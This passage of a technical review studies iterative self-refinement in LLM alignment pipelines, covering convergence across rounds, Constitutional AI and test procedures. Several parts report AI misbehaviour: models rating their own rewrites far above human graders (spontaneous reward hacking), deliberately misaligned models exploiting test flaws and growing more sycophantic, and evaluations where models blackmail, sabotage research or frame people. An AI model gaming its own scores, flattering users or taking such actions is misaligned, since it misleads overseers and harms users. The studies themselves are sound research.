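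Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure the share of statements in each version that agreed with the original. The share was still falling at round 100. In translation between English and French, it fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped falling when the temperature was close to zero, but it fell throughout at temperature 1.

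The most extreme chains passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round and used two models. After ten rounds, only about 5% of the statements agreed with the original, and after 100 rounds about 4%. In a simpler chain through Thai alone, a report of a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs became a story about a small car that received compensation after a rock caused an explosion. The final texts in these chains retained little of the originals and were useless as translations.

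Chains can also change suddenly after many rounds of little change. In one experiment, Mistral 7B repeatedly continued a text about making a board game accessible. The text contained 12 hashtags in round 13 and 283 in round 14. A developer who stopped after ten rounds would have seen no sign of this.

### Whether the start still matters

The hashtag example comes from Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, which measured how much the results depend on the starting text more directly than the other studies did. They ran six models five times from each of 20 human-written texts, for 50 rounds per run. They told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. After each round, they measured the new text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

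For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = a + s × initial.

The slope s is 0 when the starting value no longer matters and 1 when all its influence remains. If every further 50 rounds had the same effect, the property would approach a/(1 − s), called the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. In the two-state examples, the slope is the fraction of the initial gap that remains. After four rounds, it is 0.008 for objectionable content and 0.81 for the lecturing tone.

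Perez and colleagues found an attractor by this definition for every model, task and property. Rephrasing had the weakest attraction and continuing the strongest, and their strengths differed by 0.22 to 0.42. Toxicity had stronger attraction than the other three properties and fell quickly to near zero. One starting text was an angry message ending a friendship. After 50 rounds, rephrasing by GPT-3.5 had turned it into a calmer message that still ended the friendship, and continuing had turned it into a tribute to a dead friend.

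An attractor in this sense does not imply that the chain has mixed. If the slope is 0.5 after 50 rounds and the pull continues at the same rate, the slope will take about 330 rounds in total to fall to 0.01. But the pull may have stopped. Suppose every text moves halfway towards some common value in the first five rounds and then stops changing. The slope at round 50 is again 0.5, and the formula gives the common value as the attractor, although no text will ever reach it.

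Measuring the slope again after 100 rounds separates the two cases. If all the chains are approaching one attractor at a steady rate, the slope should be the square of its value after 50 rounds, or 0.25. If the texts are trapped, it stays at 0.5. Perez and colleagues ran a related check by fitting the line to the first ten rounds and visually comparing its predictions with the values at round 50. The values had moved in the predicted direction, but this does not show whether they would have kept moving. A straight line can also hide separate regions. With the Llama 3 models, positivity split into two groups, which a single attractor position cannot describe.

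The results do show that one round can be a poor guide to later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first round, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine rounds. This is a measured case of the reversal between two kernels described in the earlier example of prompts A and B.

Higher temperatures also strengthened attraction for Llama 3 8B in rephrasing and inspiration. The near-zero temperature used by Mohamed and colleagues had the opposite effect, keeping the facts close to the original. The settings that make a text stop changing soonest may therefore also preserve the most of its first draft. A developer who lowers the temperature to get a cleaner convergence curve could be making the text depend more on that draft.

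Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, measures how close each text is in meaning to the previous text and to the first. Repeated paraphrasing settled into a stable region, while repeated negation did not. If the texts stay close to both, the chain may be trapped near its start. If a chain stabilizes far from its start, chains from other starts may still have settled elsewhere. Tacheny saw no cycles in paraphrasing, probably because alternating paraphrases have nearly the same meaning and fall into the same region.

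In most of these experiments, the current text contains all the content, so the result should depend somewhat on the starting text. None of the studies in the table compared different draft answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for alignment data.

| Study | Starts | Comparison between starts |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One version of each abstract | None |
| Wang and colleagues | One version of each text | None |
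| Geng and colleagues | One version of each sentence | None beyond the effect of sentence length on variety |
| Mohamed and colleagues | One version of each document | None; each text compared with its own original |
| Perez and colleagues | 20 texts with different content | Final properties against initial ones |
| Gurkan and colleagues | Three programs for each of 50 prompts | Number of distinct programs visited |

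Gurkan and colleagues came close to testing whether chains from different starts reach the same programs. Their prompts specified no purpose that the program had to keep, so chains from all three starting programs used the same kernel. Chains from the largest program visited a somewhat larger number of distinct programs, but the counts overlapped heavily. Even equal counts wouldn't show that the chains visited the same programs, and the study does not report how much the sets of visited programs overlapped.

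A comparison of chains started from different drafts needs a control, because chains from an identical start can end up in different places by chance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, sorted the outputs of 30-step GPT-4o-mini loops into clusters of similar texts. When the loop kept adding to a transcript, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. If chains from different drafts of one answer ended in different clusters 45% of the time, only ten of those percentage points could be due to the drafts. With 200 independent pairs of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about five points, so this effect would be barely detectable.

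## How alignment pipelines choose the number of rounds

Pipelines that produce alignment data usually run between one and four rounds, far fewer than these experiments. Most developers fix the number in advance, and a few use a reward model to determine when to stop. Several have published scores for each round, but they collected those scores to test whether revision improves answers, not whether the chain has converged.

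### Four rounds in Constitutional AI

The best-known fixed number of rounds is four, used in Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues started with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. A model trained only to be helpful drafted an answer to each prompt, then critiqued and revised it four times at temperature 1, with one of 16 principles drawn at random each round. They give no reason for choosing four when they describe the method.

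"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that, in the samples its researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes helped further, but less obviously. The researchers also scored the drafts and revisions with preference models, which are reward models trained on human comparisons of answers. The harmlessness score rose with every revision up to the fourth, while the helpfulness score fell. The paper warns that high scores are poorly calibrated, so a further rise at the top of the scale may not mean that people would prefer the answer.

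Poor calibration matters less for testing convergence. At equilibrium, the average of any fixed score stays the same from round to round, even if the score measures nothing useful. If the average harmlessness score is still rising at the fourth revision by more than the sampling error, that is evidence that the chain had not reached equilibrium.

Extra rounds also expose each answer to more of the principles. With four random draws, the chance that an answer is never checked against a given principle is (15/16)⁴, or 77%. Getting that below 5% would take 47 rounds. Many of the 16 principles overlap, so missing one matters mainly for the few that target a specific problem. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no clear effect on harmlessness scores. They expected a larger set to produce more varied answers, which help in later training, but did not measure this in detail.

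Convergence was less of a practical concern because the revision stage was mainly meant to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, and reinforcement learning could correct faults left over from the drafts. But its training signal for harm came from an AI judge's comparisons between pairs of answers, both written by the model trained on the revisions. If both answers contain the same inherited fault, the comparison provides no signal to remove it.

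### Which revisions go into training

Bai and colleagues' overview describes training on the final revised responses, but their method section describes training on the revisions from all rounds, so it is unclear which they used. Using every round gives the first drafts more influence, as in the earlier two-state example. The training set also included two ordinary helpful answers to each of 135,296 other prompts, so revisions make up 73% of the examples if all four rounds are included and 40% if only the last is.

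They also trained separate models on the revisions up to the first, second, third and fourth rounds. Comparing these models would show how much the number of rounds affects the finished assistant, but where they discuss the number of revisions, they give scores only for the revisions themselves.

Other developers keep a draft if it already looks safe. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving a model's safety training during later fine-tuning, uses a separate safety classifier to check each answer and revises only the unsafe ones. Training on the revised answers gave better safety than leaving those cases out. Revising only unsafe answers makes every answer that passes the check a fixed point. In the two-state example, a perfect classifier would reduce the spoiling probability to zero, so with enough rounds the objectionable share would approach zero instead of 14.3%. But any other feature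 of a safe draft, such as a lecturing tone, would enter the training set unchanged, no matter how many rounds the developer allowed.

*Reflect* (2026) trained one version of GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 final revisions and another with DPO on 1,364 pairs of original and revised answers. The DPO run used β = 0.1, which in the ideal case analysed earlier would push a slowly changing feature, such as a lecturing tone, well past its equilibrium share.

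### Stopping after one revision

Several later pipelines revise each answer only once. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a version in which the model drafts with greedy decoding and refines at temperature 0.6. Greedy decoding gives essentially one draft per prompt, so rerunning the procedure with new random seeds can't show whether the final answer depends on the draft. To test this, the developer would have to supply different drafts.

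How much one revision achieves depends heavily on the model. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models of seven to nine billion parameters on 90 harmful requests. They first disabled the models' tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from the critique and revision. The two models based on Llama improved most, and the one trained for step-by-step reasoning produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less.

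Gemma and Qwen often failed to notice the harm when writing the critique, and some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. The ordinary Llama model often noticed the harm but added warnings instead of removing the dangerous content. A second round might not help much in either case. If the model doesn't recognise a problem in the first critique, it will probably miss it in the next one too, so the repair rate would fall after the first round, as it did in the earlier example with blatant and subtle faults. Chacón Menke and Tan did not run a second round or train on the revisions.

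*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) used one round of critique and revision. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters drafted answers to harmful questions, and each answer was critiqued and revised once. Zhang trained the model on about 10,000 of the revised answers, then applied DPO to about 5,000 pairs of new answers, with GPT-4o choosing the less harmful answer in each pair. The success rate of attacks on the model fell from 71% to 42%. Its average score on a conversation benchmark also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, with most of the loss in the second turn.

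The trained model also ended some answers by repeating polite closing sentences, such as wishing the user a great day, over and over, a fault Zhang calls model collapse. Zhang attributed this to repeated emojis in many of the revisions and suggested that a larger model would have handled them better. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by removing the emojis and training again. Counting emojis in the drafts and revisions would show whether the revision step was adding them. If it was, extra rounds could have made the problem worse even as the answers became less harmful.

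### Better principles or more rounds

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu et al., 2026) gives an explicit reason for stopping after one round. Its method sorts each prompt into one or more of five legal themes, such as fraud or discrimination, and then shows the model the relevant articles of the French penal code. The paper argues that the model doesn't need several rounds with different principles because it sees all of these articles at once. This answers the concern that one round might miss relevant principles, but a second round with the same articles could still change the model's answer.

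The paper compares its method with four rounds of the original Constitutional AI procedure on 1,000 adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

| Model | First drafts | Constitutional AI, four rounds | Statutory AI, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

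A second judge gave higher rates but ranked the methods in the same order. The single round also took less than half the time. But the two methods differ in much more than the number of rounds. The legal version uses principles chosen to fit each prompt, and its revision instructions rule out harmful content even in fiction. The experiment shows that one round with one set of prompts can beat four rounds with another, but not how many rounds either set needs.

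The scores after the last round are not enough to answer that question. If each round of the Constitutional AI procedure repaired 30.5% of Gemini's harmful answers and never spoiled a good one, the harmful share would fall from 62.3% to 14.5% after four rounds, which matches the result. After eight rounds it would be 3.4%, slightly below the figure for Statutory AI. The kernel from the two-state example, with a repair probability of 0.6 and a spoiling probability of 0.1, fits almost as well. It gives 14.7% after four rounds but still 14.3% after eight. The harmful share after the first round would distinguish the two cases, since it would be 43% in the first and 29% in the second, but Delage and colleagues report no scores for the intermediate rounds.

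### Three refinements

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs’ Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, use three refinements per draft in a pipeline called EVOLVE. They first checked whether existing models could improve their own answers. A reward model scored the drafts and each refinement, with higher scores for better answers:

| Model | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
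|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.77 | 6.55 | 5.97 | 5.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.38 | −0.26 | −1.76 | −2.44 |

With two other refinement prompts, all three models again scored lower after three rounds than at the start. If a developer used any of these models without further training, the best number of rounds by this measure would be zero.

Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a Llama base model to refine answers before using it to make data. The trained model wrote a draft and three refinements for each of 5,000 prompts. They made preference pairs from these answers, trained the model again, and repeated the process with 10,000 new prompts. Retraining changes both the drafts and the kernel, so the second dataset doesn't continue the chains from the first.

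In one version, they always used the draft as the rejected answer and the third refinement as the chosen one. A reward model scored the refinement higher in 68% of pairs in the first dataset and 63% in the second, so by this measure more than a third of the chains in the second dataset ended no better than they began. In their main version, they used the reward model's scores to form the pairs. The chosen answer could then come from any round, so the training data no longer followed the distribution of a single round.

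They also replaced the refinement chains with independent samples, which tests whether refinement adds anything beyond having several answers to choose from. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the final model's direct answers won 45.0% of comparisons when it was trained on refinements and 40.7% when it was trained on independent samples. These win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

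Their refinement prompt is unusual in letting the model write a new response if the draft is poor, instead of improving it, which could speed up mixing. If the model started afresh 30% of the time and ignored the draft when it did, only 34% of chains would finish three rounds without a fresh start. In practice the draft stays in the prompt, and the model probably restarts less often when the draft looks good, so good drafts may keep much more of their influence.

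### Stopping when the reward stops rising

*Unlocking Recursive Thinking of LLMs* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of rounds vary. In each round, the model writes several criticisms of the current answer and several improved answers for each criticism. A reward model picks the best improved answer, which the next round starts from. The process stops when no improved answer scores higher than the current one. The best answer usually came from one of the first three rounds.

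This rule selects for high reward and does not test for convergence. The chain never accepts a lower-scoring answer, so it can stop at the best answer reachable from its starting draft, while a chain that starts from another draft stops at a different answer. It can also stop by bad luck. If a round produces four revisions and each independently has a 30% chance of beating the current answer, all four fail 24% of the time.

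The result also depends on the measure used to judge improvement. In an earlier stage of their pipeline, Zhang and colleagues refined a trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval questions for two rounds:

| | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 37.0% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Win rate corrected for length | 36.2% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Average length in characters | 2,179 | 2,562 | 2,963 |

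A developer using the plain win rate would keep the second round, but one correcting for length would stop after the first. In longer runs, quality barely improved after the second round, but the answers kept getting longer. The reward model tended to score longer answers higher, and Zhang and colleagues later added a training step to counteract this. Other developers address length in the prompt. For example, the revision template in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) includes an instruction to keep the answer short and clear.

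Zhang and colleagues stored the whole sequence of drafts, criticisms and improvements, and trained a new model to produce such a sequence before its final answer. The new model therefore learned when to stop as well as how to revise. A bias in the reward model's stopping decisions could carry over to the new model, which runs without the reward model.

Their refining model also improved answers by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so refinement can help with drafts from other models. But they compared overall win rates, which don't show whether the refined answers still differed depending on which model wrote the draft.

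### Current training at Anthropic

Anthropic still uses written principles to produce training data. When it announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses it to generate conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses for training future versions. Fortune (2026) reported that the model critiques and revises its own responses as part of this training method. The announcement doesn't specify a number of rounds or a stopping rule.

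*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about an Anthropic dataset of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude first drafts a response under instructions to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then reads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to follow that section more closely. Each prompt therefore gets one draft and one rewrite.

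The trained models were tested in fictional situations where an AI system could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model trained on the rewritten responses misbehaved about 1% of the time. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, close to the 22% reported for Claude Sonnet 4 before this kind of training. These rates measure the trained model's behaviour, so they are stronger evidence of a benefit than a judge's scores for the rewrites.

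But the comparison is between no rewrite and one, so it doesn't show what a second would do. A rate of 1% also leaves little room for improvement on this test. Further rounds could change features the test doesn't measure, such as length or excessive caution. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied the techniques in their post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Their description of this dataset doesn't give the number of rounds used for the rest of Claude's training data.

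### Published practice compared

None of the accounts below describes a comparison between chains started from different drafts of an answer to the same prompt.

| Pipeline | Rounds | Stopping rule | Different starts compared? | Longer chains tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 4 | Fixed number | None described | None described |
| Chacón Menke and Tan | 1 | Fixed number | No | No |
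| Zhang | 1 | Fixed number | No | No |
| Delage and colleagues | 1 | Fixed number | No | Only a four-round baseline with other prompts |
| Zeng and colleagues | 3 | Fixed number | None described | None described |
| Zhang and colleagues | Varies; best usually 1 to 3 | No improvement in reward | Only win rates, with drafts from other models | Yes; length kept growing |
| Kutasov and colleagues | 1 | Fixed number | None described | None described |

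## Refinement rounds scored by outside measures

To show whether answers improve from round to round, a score must not depend on the refining model's own judgement. Human ratings, answer keys and tests of whether a program runs faster meet this condition. Scores from a second language model meet it only partly, because that model may share the refining model's errors. Experiments with such measures have found steady gains, plateaus and declines.

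### Self-Refine's results by round

Madaan and colleagues published some of the first scores by round, averaged over ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Task | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

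On the concept task, each gain was roughly half the one before. If that pattern continued, the score would level off at about 53. On the programming task, most of the gain came in the first round.

Self-refinement barely improved performance on math problems. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of solutions was that everything looked good. The gains exceeded five percentage points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

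### When the model's score and an outside score diverge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's own scores and human scores for the same texts to look for reward hacking, in which a measure of quality rises while the quality itself does not. They started with 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. In each of five rounds, the model acted as judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and writing feedback, and then as author, rewriting the essay. Three human annotators then graded each version using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same chain of rewrites.

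When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, its scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores for its later versions rose.

The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones. When GPT-3.5 judged each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, the two sets of scores stayed close. The gap was also statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of past rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one.

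A model can overrate its own work even without a long shared history. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran six models for up to ten rounds on translation, mathematics and the concept task, showing them only the latest text and feedback. A rewrite replaced the current text only if the model gave it a higher score. Self-bias is the average amount by which the model's score exceeds the true one. For translation, scores ran from −25 for many severe errors to 0 for none, and a graduate student graded samples of translations from Yoruba to English:

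| Model | Self-bias on drafts | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement over the ten rounds, although an automatic measure of fluency rose. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic as one about rats that had developed diabetes. Two rounds of rewording did not fix the mistake. GPT-4 then gave its translation a perfect score of 0, while the human score was still −11.

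The acceptance rule could produce some of this growth even if the models had no preference for their own writing. Suppose all eleven versions of a translation are equally good, and each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The highest score will be too high by 1.59 standard deviations on average, or 6.5 points, which equals the rise for GPT-4. Selection among independent samples has a similar effect. When Llama 2 7B chose the best of 32 of its own translations, its self-bias was 20.9, compared with 8.8 for a single translation.

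Selection can't explain everything, though. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations that another system had produced. The paraphrases were worse than the original translations, but all three models overrated the paraphrases more than the originals.

### Quality that rises and then falls

An outside score can also peak after a few rounds. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) had a system revise its advice to rice growers ten times. Crop scientists and language models then scored every version:

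| Evaluators | Draft | Highest score | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

Both groups' ratings declined, but the language models still rated the final version above the draft, while the scientists rated it well below. A developer who relied on the language models would conclude that ten rounds were better than none.

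The two-state examples with a single feature can't produce such a peak, because each share moves steadily towards its limit, but two features can if they change at different speeds. In the earlier example, refinement quickly removes objectionable content and slowly adds lecturing. If the two faults are independent, the share of answers with neither rises from 9% among the drafts to 54% after one round and 67% after three, then falls to 53% after ten rounds and 17% at equilibrium.

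In several experiments, one quality improved while another got worse, as helpfulness did in Constitutional AI. *GIER* (2025) had models revise answers to questions about privacy policies. Each round found more of the relevant sentences, but a growing share of the selected sentences were irrelevant. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that over ten rounds, code looked more sophisticated while security vulnerabilities accumulated, and more of them appeared in later rounds. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) studied 96 refinement chains with GPT-4o and found that security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the prompts explicitly asked the model to strengthen it.

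*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found a similar decline in a pipeline for fine-tuning data. Without a judge, the answers grew longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. When a judge kept only the revisions it preferred, the fourth version beat the draft every time. That result is outside evidence of quality only if the final comparisons were made by a different evaluator from the judge that selected the answers.

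### Tests on stronger models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 problems ranging from law essays to statistics. GPT-4.1 checked each answer against about ten requirements, usually derived from a reference answer. An answer passed only if it met all of them.

The models improved very little when given up to four chances to revise without feedback. Gemini's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. Some models improved more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

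In the benchmark, the models could decide when to stop but weren't asked to score themselves. On average, most stopped around the third or fourth turn, although even the best model's answers failed more than two thirds of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Why performance can level off

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied six tasks, including removing toxic language and avoiding social stereotypes. They repeated a general instruction, such as a request for an unbiased answer, for five or ten rounds. Performance improved on every task and then levelled off, typically after one round for multiple-choice tasks and after about six for removing toxic language.

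The researchers attribute this to changes inside the model. They trained a classifier to recognise toxicity and used it to measure how closely the model's internal activations matched a non-toxic concept. Over the rounds, this match stabilised and the sampled answers varied less in meaning. In their account, the repeated instruction activates a moral concept, which narrows the range of likely answers until further rounds make little difference.

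Changes in the measured concept predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty would rise or fall between two rounds. This supports a link between the two but doesn't show that one causes the other. If uncertainty usually falls, always predicting a fall could also be quite accurate. The prompts contained the whole conversation, so the answers may have stabilised partly because the model copied its earlier ones.

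Immoral instructions also led to convergence, but to a more toxic internal state than prompts with no correction produced. Repeating an instruction can therefore stabilise a model's behaviour whether the instruction is good or bad.

Accuracy can also plateau because models rarely change their answers. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, models mostly kept their first answer through repeated correction, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy was stable because the final answer still depended on the first draft.

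Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this kind of dependence by changing the accuracy of the first answers, and found that the final accuracy converged to the same value each time. Their prompt only asked the question again, which may have made the first answer easier to abandon. They also used repair and spoiling rates from one round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched results from eight models on eight datasets.

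Such predictions fail when the rates change. In *RefineBench*, DeepSeek-R1's first revision broke 6% of what was correct and fixed 3% of what was wrong. These are evidently percentages of individual requirements, since far fewer whole answers were correct. In the second revision, the rates rose to 43% and 14%. At the first revision's rates, 43% of requirements would have been correct after two revisions, but only 33% were.

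### Long chains that find correct answers

In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu and colleagues run chains far longer and model each problem with its own two-state chain. As in the earlier two-state model, the stationary accuracy is r/(r + s), where r is the repair probability and s is the spoiling probability.

They ran 64 chains per problem on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on those from 2025. Majority votes also solved five of the nine problems that the model had previously failed. Results for six of the nine show how much the long-run accuracy varied:

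| Problem | Single attempts | Last ten rounds | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18% | 80% | Correct |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40% | Correct |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0% | 25% | Correct |
| Regions of a disk | 7.5% | 20% | Correct |
| Function with two minima | 3.8% | 6.3% | Wrong |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | Wrong |

The majority vote on the disk problem was correct even though only 20% of the solutions were, because the wrong solutions gave many different answers. A pipeline that stores one final answer per chain gets no benefit from the vote, so 80% of its stored answers to that problem would be wrong.

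If each round is more likely to repair an incorrect answer than to spoil a correct one, most answers will eventually be correct, but accuracy may still end up lower than it was for the drafts. Suppose 80% of drafts are correct, and each round repairs an incorrect answer with probability 0.1 and spoils a correct one with probability 0.05. Accuracy then falls to 74% after four rounds and eventually to 67%, the stationary accuracy. *MarkovScale* (2026) derives formulas for when further rounds help in a two-state model of this kind. In these examples, further rounds help only if the drafts' accuracy is below the stationary accuracy.

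### What makes further rounds useful

Refinement works better when the feedback contains information the model didn't use in its draft. In *RefineBench*, Gemini's pass rate reached 31.3% without feedback, 75.8% when the prompt included the full checklist, and 94.7% when the feedback named the unmet requirements. When the feedback named only half of them, the tested models fixed those but had much more trouble with the rest. These checklists contain part of the solution, so a general principle such as "avoid harm" would probably help less.

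Whether refinement helps also depends on the source of the feedback. In *FinLFQA* (2025), which tested long answers to financial questions, every model did worse after refining with its own feedback. Llama 3.2 3B improved with feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model, but the smaller Llama 3.2 1B did not. Xu and colleagues likewise found that translations improved when the feedback came from a system that could see a reference translation.

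More rounds are less likely to remove an error that the writer and judge share. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained deliberately misaligned models on their own refined answers. Their exploitation of flaws in tests and scoring rules fell by about ten percentage points, but their sycophancy, measured as agreement with a user's wrong arithmetic, rose by 7.8 points. Training on unrefined answers did not raise sycophancy. A model that tends to agree with users may not flag the same tendency in a draft. Across several similar training methods, the increase almost disappeared in Llama models that were already instruction-tuned, so ordinary assistants may be less vulnerable.

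An independent check on the answer can expose shared errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer tended to reward plausibility. When a judge had to commit to its own answer before scoring the candidate, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method works for questions with a definite answer but is harder to apply to tone or ethical judgement. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy approached 100% with a perfect verifier that protected every correct solution.

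An unreliable verifier can end a chain on a wrong answer. The stricter scheme mentioned earlier, which stops after five consecutive passes or ten consecutive failures, solved only two of the nine hard problems. A verifier that passes a wrong solution 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 7.8% chance of passing it five times in a row. Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version with no limit on failures. They prove that a chain starting from a wrong solution ends on a correct one at most half the time if the chance of five consecutive passes for a wrong solution is at least as high as the chance of repair after a failed check.

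Starting again is sometimes better than refining an earlier attempt. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that errors in earlier attempts biased later ones. With GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy fell over successive rounds of refinement, while majority voting over independent solutions improved with more solutions.

### Stopping before equilibrium

A chain can mix perfectly and still converge to an undesirable distribution. In the example with two faults, every draft leads to the same equilibrium, but only 17% of answers at equilibrium have neither fault, compared with 67% after three rounds. A developer who kept adding rounds until R-hat was close to 1 would make the data worse. Similarly, the energy-based models whose images degraded in long runs produced better images in short ones.

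The objection to early stopping is that it makes the result depend on an arbitrary K. An outside measure can make the choice less arbitrary, but only for a particular set of drafts. Suppose the developer switches to a better drafting model, with objectionable content in 5% of answers instead of 90% and the same rate of lecturing. Then 86% of drafts have neither fault, and three rounds with the old refining model and prompt reduce that to 69%, so the best number of rounds has changed from three to zero. The same problem can occur within one dataset if some prompts produce much better drafts than others.

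Repeated distillation can also undo the protection, because the rounds add up across generations. After four generations of three rounds each, only 50% of answers have neither fault.

Changing the refinement prompt may help more than choosing K carefully. Suppose a new instruction cuts the probability of adding a lecture from 0.04 to 0.001 per round and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. With the original drafts, 75% of answers have neither fault after three rounds, and 78% have neither at equilibrium. The developer then no longer needs to stop early to prevent lecturing, but would still have to check that the new instruction hadn't introduced another slowly growing fault.

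## A test procedure for a refinement dataset

The procedure below is a proposal that combines diagnostics described earlier. No published pipeline appears to have run all of it. The example dataset and its results are invented, but two other fields have real experience with the same problem. Biologists use MCMC to sample evolutionary trees, which, like texts, are structured objects with no obvious average. Psychologists use chains of judgements to sample people's beliefs. In each round, a participant makes a guess from some data, and the guess determines the data for the next round. If the guesses follow Bayes' rule, the chain's equilibrium is the participants' prior belief. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) lists applications to faces, colour names and moral categories, and researchers now run such chains on language models too.

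### The dataset and the pass mark

Suppose a developer has 20,000 prompts from users in disputes with other people, and some of the prompts ask for harmful help. The developer plans to draft one answer to each prompt and refine it for four rounds. Each draft takes one model call and each round takes two, so the dataset will take 180,000 calls.

Before generating the dataset, the developer picks 50 prompts at random, prepares three different starting texts for each, and runs eight chains from each starting text. These 1,200 chains run for 24 rounds, six times the number planned for the dataset. The eight chains that share a starting text show how much answers vary by chance, so any difference between starts beyond that variation comes from the starting text.

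The developer should decide in advance which features must not depend on the draft, and how much dependence is acceptable. In this example, the share of answers with a given feature may differ by at most ten percentage points between starts at round 4, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie within that limit. This limit is strict because the starts are extreme. If two starts that differ by 100 points end up ten points apart, a new drafting model that changes the share in the drafts by 40 points would change the share in the dataset by about four.

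### Choosing the starts

For each prompt, the three starting drafts are a response that gives the user the harmful help, a flat refusal with a lecture, and an answer that a person has written to follow the principles. Sampling several drafts from one model would take less work, but they might all share the features that the test needs to vary.

A coin-flip experiment shows how much the choice of starts can matter. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 how many of ten flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. They then simulated ten flips at the predicted rate and repeated the question. Over 12 rounds, the predictions of 100 chains moved towards either no heads or all heads, which they interpret as GPT-4's prior belief about coins.

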